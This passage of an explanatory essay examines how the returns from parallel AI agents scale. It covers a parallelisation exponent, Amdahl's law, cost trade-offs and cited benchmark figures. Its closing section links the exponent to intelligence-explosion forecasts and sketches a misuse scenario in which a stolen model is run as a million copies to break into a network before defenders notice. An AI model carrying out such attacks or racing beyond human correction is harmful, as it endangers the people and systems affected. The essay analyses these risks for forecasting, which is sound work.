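Ord's broader estimate is that ten agents are worth 3 to 5 times as much as one, which puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70. Economists call a similar loss in human research "stepping on toes", because researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. Noam Brown says in Patel's interview that the loss also arises because no single agent in a group has all of the context.

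With λ at 0.5, a builder can use four agents in three ways.

| What stays the same | Total tokens | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Double | Half | As good as before |
| Time | Four times as many | As before | As good as one agent with twice the tokens |
| Total tokens | As before | A quarter | As good as one agent with half the tokens |

The bottom row shows why teams so often do worse than a single agent with the same total budget. Whenever λ is below 1, splitting a fixed budget makes the result worse. The formula assumes that a single agent can use all the tokens well, but on long jobs it often can't.

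### Finding the best number for a job

The exponent also gives a rough answer to how many agents a job deserves. Suppose a single agent would use K dollars' worth of tokens, and waiting for it to finish would cost D dollars. At the same quality, N agents cost K × N^(1−λ) in tokens and D × N^(−λ) in waiting. The sum of the two is lowest when

N = (D / K) × λ / (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.5, the best number of agents is D divided by K. If one agent would take ten hours and $50 of tokens, and each hour of delay costs the user $40, then D is $400, K is $50, and the best number is eight. Eight agents would finish in about three and a half hours at a total cost of $283, compared with $450 for one agent. Halving or doubling the number of agents would raise the total only to $300, but a hundred agents would raise it to $540, more than the cost of using one. For a job that runs overnight with nobody waiting,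 D is close to zero and one agent is enough.

A builder can measure λ by timing how long one agent and N agents take to reach the same quality:

λ = log(time for one agent / time for N agents) / log N

On ProgramBench, a task whose parts depend heavily on one another, Anthropic found that five Claude Fable 5.1 agents took half as long as one to reach the same score. This gives a λ of log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, which is slightly below Ord's range.

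Sometimes the amount of material sets a minimum number of agents. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a search for security flaws in 512 source files totaling about 2.4 million tokens. None of the current context windows mentioned so far could hold them all. If each worker reads 100,000 tokens, covering the files once takes about 24 workers, whatever the exponent.

### From sixteen agents to a thousand

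A small difference in λ has a larger effect in a larger group. The table shows how much sooner a group would match a single agent's result and how many times as many tokens it would use.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 8 |
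| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 631 | 16 |

A thousand agents would finish a year of single-agent work in about eleven and a half days with the lower exponent, and in just under three days with the higher one. The work would also cost four times as much with the lower exponent.

No published test supports the bottom rows. Brown describes OpenAI's measurements for the GPT-5.6 release in an interview translated by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. The model's Ultra mode runs four agents by default and can run more. On some benchmarks, four agents finished twice as fast at twice the cost, which matches Ord's trade. Sixteen agents followed a similar pattern but were a little less efficient. The published measurements stop there, so the estimate for 1,000 agents assumes the pattern continues over another 60-fold increase.

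Brown calls the speed-up slightly less than linear, but in his own example four agents are only twice as fast as one, while a linear speed-up would make them four times as fast. He may have had better-suited tasks in mind, because he stresses how much the result depends on the problem. 程 reports that Brown thinks web research suits parallel work extremely well and mathematics fairly well, and guesses that 10,000 agents writing a novel together would gain very little.

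### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others have finished. If these take up a share s of a single agent's time, and N agents speed up the rest by a factor of N^λ, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N^λ)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computers, with the exponent added. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however many agents there are. For 1,000 agents, the speed-up is as follows:

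| Share of work that must happen in order | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | No loss (λ = 1) | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 126 | 1,000 | None |
| 1% | 24 | 56 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

When a fifth of the work has to happen in order, even perfect coordination barely helps. Shortening the sequential steps would help more than adding agents or improving their communication.

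A sequential part could also explain Ord's starting figure, even if coordination caused no loss. If a third of the job can't be divided and the rest divides perfectly, four agents finish twice as fast as one, just as they do with λ at 0.5. But the two explanations imply very different results for larger groups. With a third of the work in sequence, sixteen agents would be 2.7 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents just under 3 times. With a constant exponent of 0.5, they would be 4 and about 32 times as fast.

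Brown's account of sixteen agents fits the constant exponent better. Anthropic's BrowseComp results look more like a cap, because ten agents were barely faster than five. Scores also differed between team sizes, so these tests don't give exact exponents. But they suggest that λ can fall quickly as a group grows, and that a builder who measures it with four agents should measure it again with sixteen before running a hundred.

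In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates groups of agents working on tasks with many dependent steps. He represents a research project as a graph in which each step can start only when the earlier steps it builds on are complete. When an agent has no steps left that it can start, a coordinator launches a new agent on a step that is ready. Chai fitted the shape of his graphs to two real searches by AI systems for better training methods, one for language models and the other for image generators.

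A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. Steps take longer as the project goes on, from 1 unit of time at the start to 10 in the deepest layer. A chain of steps from top to bottom takes 93.5 units on average. Given how Chai spreads the steps across the layers, the whole graph contains roughly 3,000 units of work, so no number of agents could complete it much more than 30 times as fast as a single agent. A group also couldn't reach the best result by skipping the long chain, because in the language-model search the best recipe was 94% of the way down.

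Chai scores each run by both the share of steps completed and the value of the best step found. The best-step score is a reason to run separate searches as well. Only about one simulated graph in six contains a recipe that reaches 0.95 on his scale, because some searches start in a more promising direction than others. If ten groups each finish a separate search, the chance that at least one reaches 0.95 is about 84%. These figures follow from the assumptions built into the graphs, so they show what is plausible for this kind of research, not what a real group would achieve.

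Faster hardware can speed up a job without dividing it. According to Arcade.dev, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol to some customers at up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. That is 7.5 times as fast as a model writing 100 tokens a second. Matching that speedup by adding agents would take 56 agents if λ is 0.5, or 18 if λ is 0.7. The faster chip also shortens the model's own thinking in the sequential steps, which extra agents can't do. If λ is 0.5, the faster chip is cheaper unless its tokens cost more than 7.5 times as much. It doesn't shorten waits for a slow website or a laboratory experiment.

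### Faster answers and harder problems

So far the exponent has measured speed. In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that extra agents mostly add speed. He accepts that groups can finish many problems sooner, but finds that their ability to solve harder problems improves much less and may stop improving. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing such work.

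Naam's main evidence is a pair of charts that compare measured gains from adding agents with the gains assumed in forecasts of runaway AI progress. In the first chart, which covers up to 100 agents, the measured gains are far smaller than the assumed ones. The second extends the curves to a billion agents, where the gap grows to several orders of magnitude. The billion-agent gap is only as reliable as the extrapolation, and Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like.

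He also cites figures on OpenAI's own researchers, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If we treat tokens as agents and experiments as output, λ would be about 0.1. This isn't a measurement of λ, because experiments need chips and time as well as ideas, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether they became more ambitious. The figures do show that AI activity can increase enormously while the number of experiments, one of the things it is for, increases only a little.

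Ord and Naam can both be right, because benchmark scores usually rise slowly with computation, so adding agents can produce a large gain in speed but only a modest gain in score. Suppose each doubling of a single agent's tokens adds 2 points to its score. With λ at 0.5, a thousand agents running for the same length of time do as well as one agent using about 32 times the tokens. That is five doublings, so they add 10 points. A million agents add 20 points. The thousand agents could instead match the single agent's original score about 32 times as fast.

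OpenAI says its parallel agents finish tasks faster and produce better results. Arcade.dev reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in ordinary use and 91.9% in Ultra mode. This 3.1-point gain is useful because it removes more than a quarter of the errors, but Ultra mode also uses more tokens.

Speed and ability are also harder to distinguish on very long problems. If one agent would need forty years to find a proof and a group would need a week, then in practice only the group can find it. The Navier–Stokes run may have been such a case. Naam's argument is strongest for problems that a single agent would never solve however long it ran, because extra copies have the same blind spots.

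Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wonders how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. That improvement is a good reason for builders to repeat the comparison with each new model instead of choosing the number of agents once.

### Whether the exponent will rise

Every exponent measured so far describes particular models, and models are getting better at working together. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, predicted that developers would train models to coordinate instead of relying on prompts. OpenAI now trains its models to do this. In the interview that 林 translated, Brown agrees that layers of organisation, including something like middle managers, appeared in his team's groups of agents without anyone designing them. He adds that OpenAI gives the models some guidance on sensible ways to communicate,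 and that they were trained on a great deal of writing about how people organise work.

Mollick's view that AI can learn to organise work suggests the same, and Clark thinks returns could grow as researchers learn how to make agents coordinate productively. Anthropic's tests give both views some support. Mythos 5 did far better than other Claude models at pooling facts scattered among agents, and newer models merged more of their code when building a game, though mostly by avoiding one another's files. Neither test measured the exponent λ, so nobody has shown that it is rising.

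In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives reasons to expect a large improvement over human teams. New instances start with identical weights, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But he expects a one-time jump, after which further gains would have to come from research into coordination itself. He also considers the similarity of today's instances a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

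Better coordination doesn't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If these make up 5% of a job, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 makes 1,000 agents about 40% faster. Without such steps, the same increase would make them four times as fast.

### Why the exponent matters for AI risk

Forecasters use the same exponent to estimate whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress keeps accelerating. If that happened, people might have very little time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

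In a simple version of the standard model, A is the efficiency of AI software, R is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, so an explosion requires the ratio r = λ/β to exceed 1.

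For example, if β were 0.6, an exponent of 0.5 would give r = 0.83 and progress would slow, while an exponent of 0.7 would give r = 1.17 and progress would accelerate. Both exponents lie within Ord's range, allowing for rounding. Ord had hoped to find a lower exponent for AI agents, which would have made an explosion less likely, but concludes that this "appears to not be the case".

A favourable ratio may still not be enough, because research also needs chips for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a model in which research inputs are about two-thirds computation and one-third labour. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software adds only to the labour. This divides the effective return, r, by about three and brings it below 1. In the example, it would fall from 1.17 to 0.39. The result depends heavily on the assumption that extra thinking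 can't make up for a lack of experiments, which the post proposes testing by randomly assigning computation budgets to researchers.

Brown, who works at a laboratory, holds a similar view. According to 许, he thinks mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking, while machine-learning research has to wait for models to train and experiments to finish. He doesn't expect progress to become a hundred times as fast overnight. He considers a threefold speedup enormous, and says he can't rule out a 50% or tenfold speedup either.

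Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to using a constant exponent at all. With λ at 0.5, every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%, however many there already are. He argues that no number of engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. At any moment, only so many researchers can do useful work at once, and what he calls parallelization technology raises that limit. Examples include simulators that allow tests to run side by side and Anthropic's agent teams.

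Whether an explosion occurs then depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What follows in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of AI research effort | The standard forecast holds |
| More slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating |

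Past data provide little evidence about which row applies, because a shortage of researchers was, Trammell believes, usually the tighter limit. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but considers its timing much less certain than the usual estimates suggest.

Naam is more doubtful. In an earlier essay, he tentatively estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and he doesn't think running agents in parallel will make up the difference. He plans to revise his view as new measurements appear. He and Ord disagree partly about which measurement to use. A forecast based on how much sooner agents finish a known task will look more alarming than one based on how much harder a task they can solve, and AI research probably needs both kinds of improvement.

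The exponent also matters for a model that never improves itself. Anyone with enough chips can run many copies of it, including someone who has stolen it. In a day, a thousand copies could do about a month of single-agent work if λ is 0.5, and about four months if λ is 0.7. A million copies could do nearly three years of work in a day at 0.5, and more than forty years at 0.7. A task such as breaking into a network might then be over before the defenders noticed it, even if one copy could do every step. Steps that must be done in order would slow an attacker's agents just as they slow a researcher's.

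All of these forecasts rest on measurements of a few agents, and Trammell proposes a way to extend those measurements to larger groups. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Fixing the time helps distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. To turn the results into an exponent, the researchers would also need to let a single agent work on the problem for much longer.
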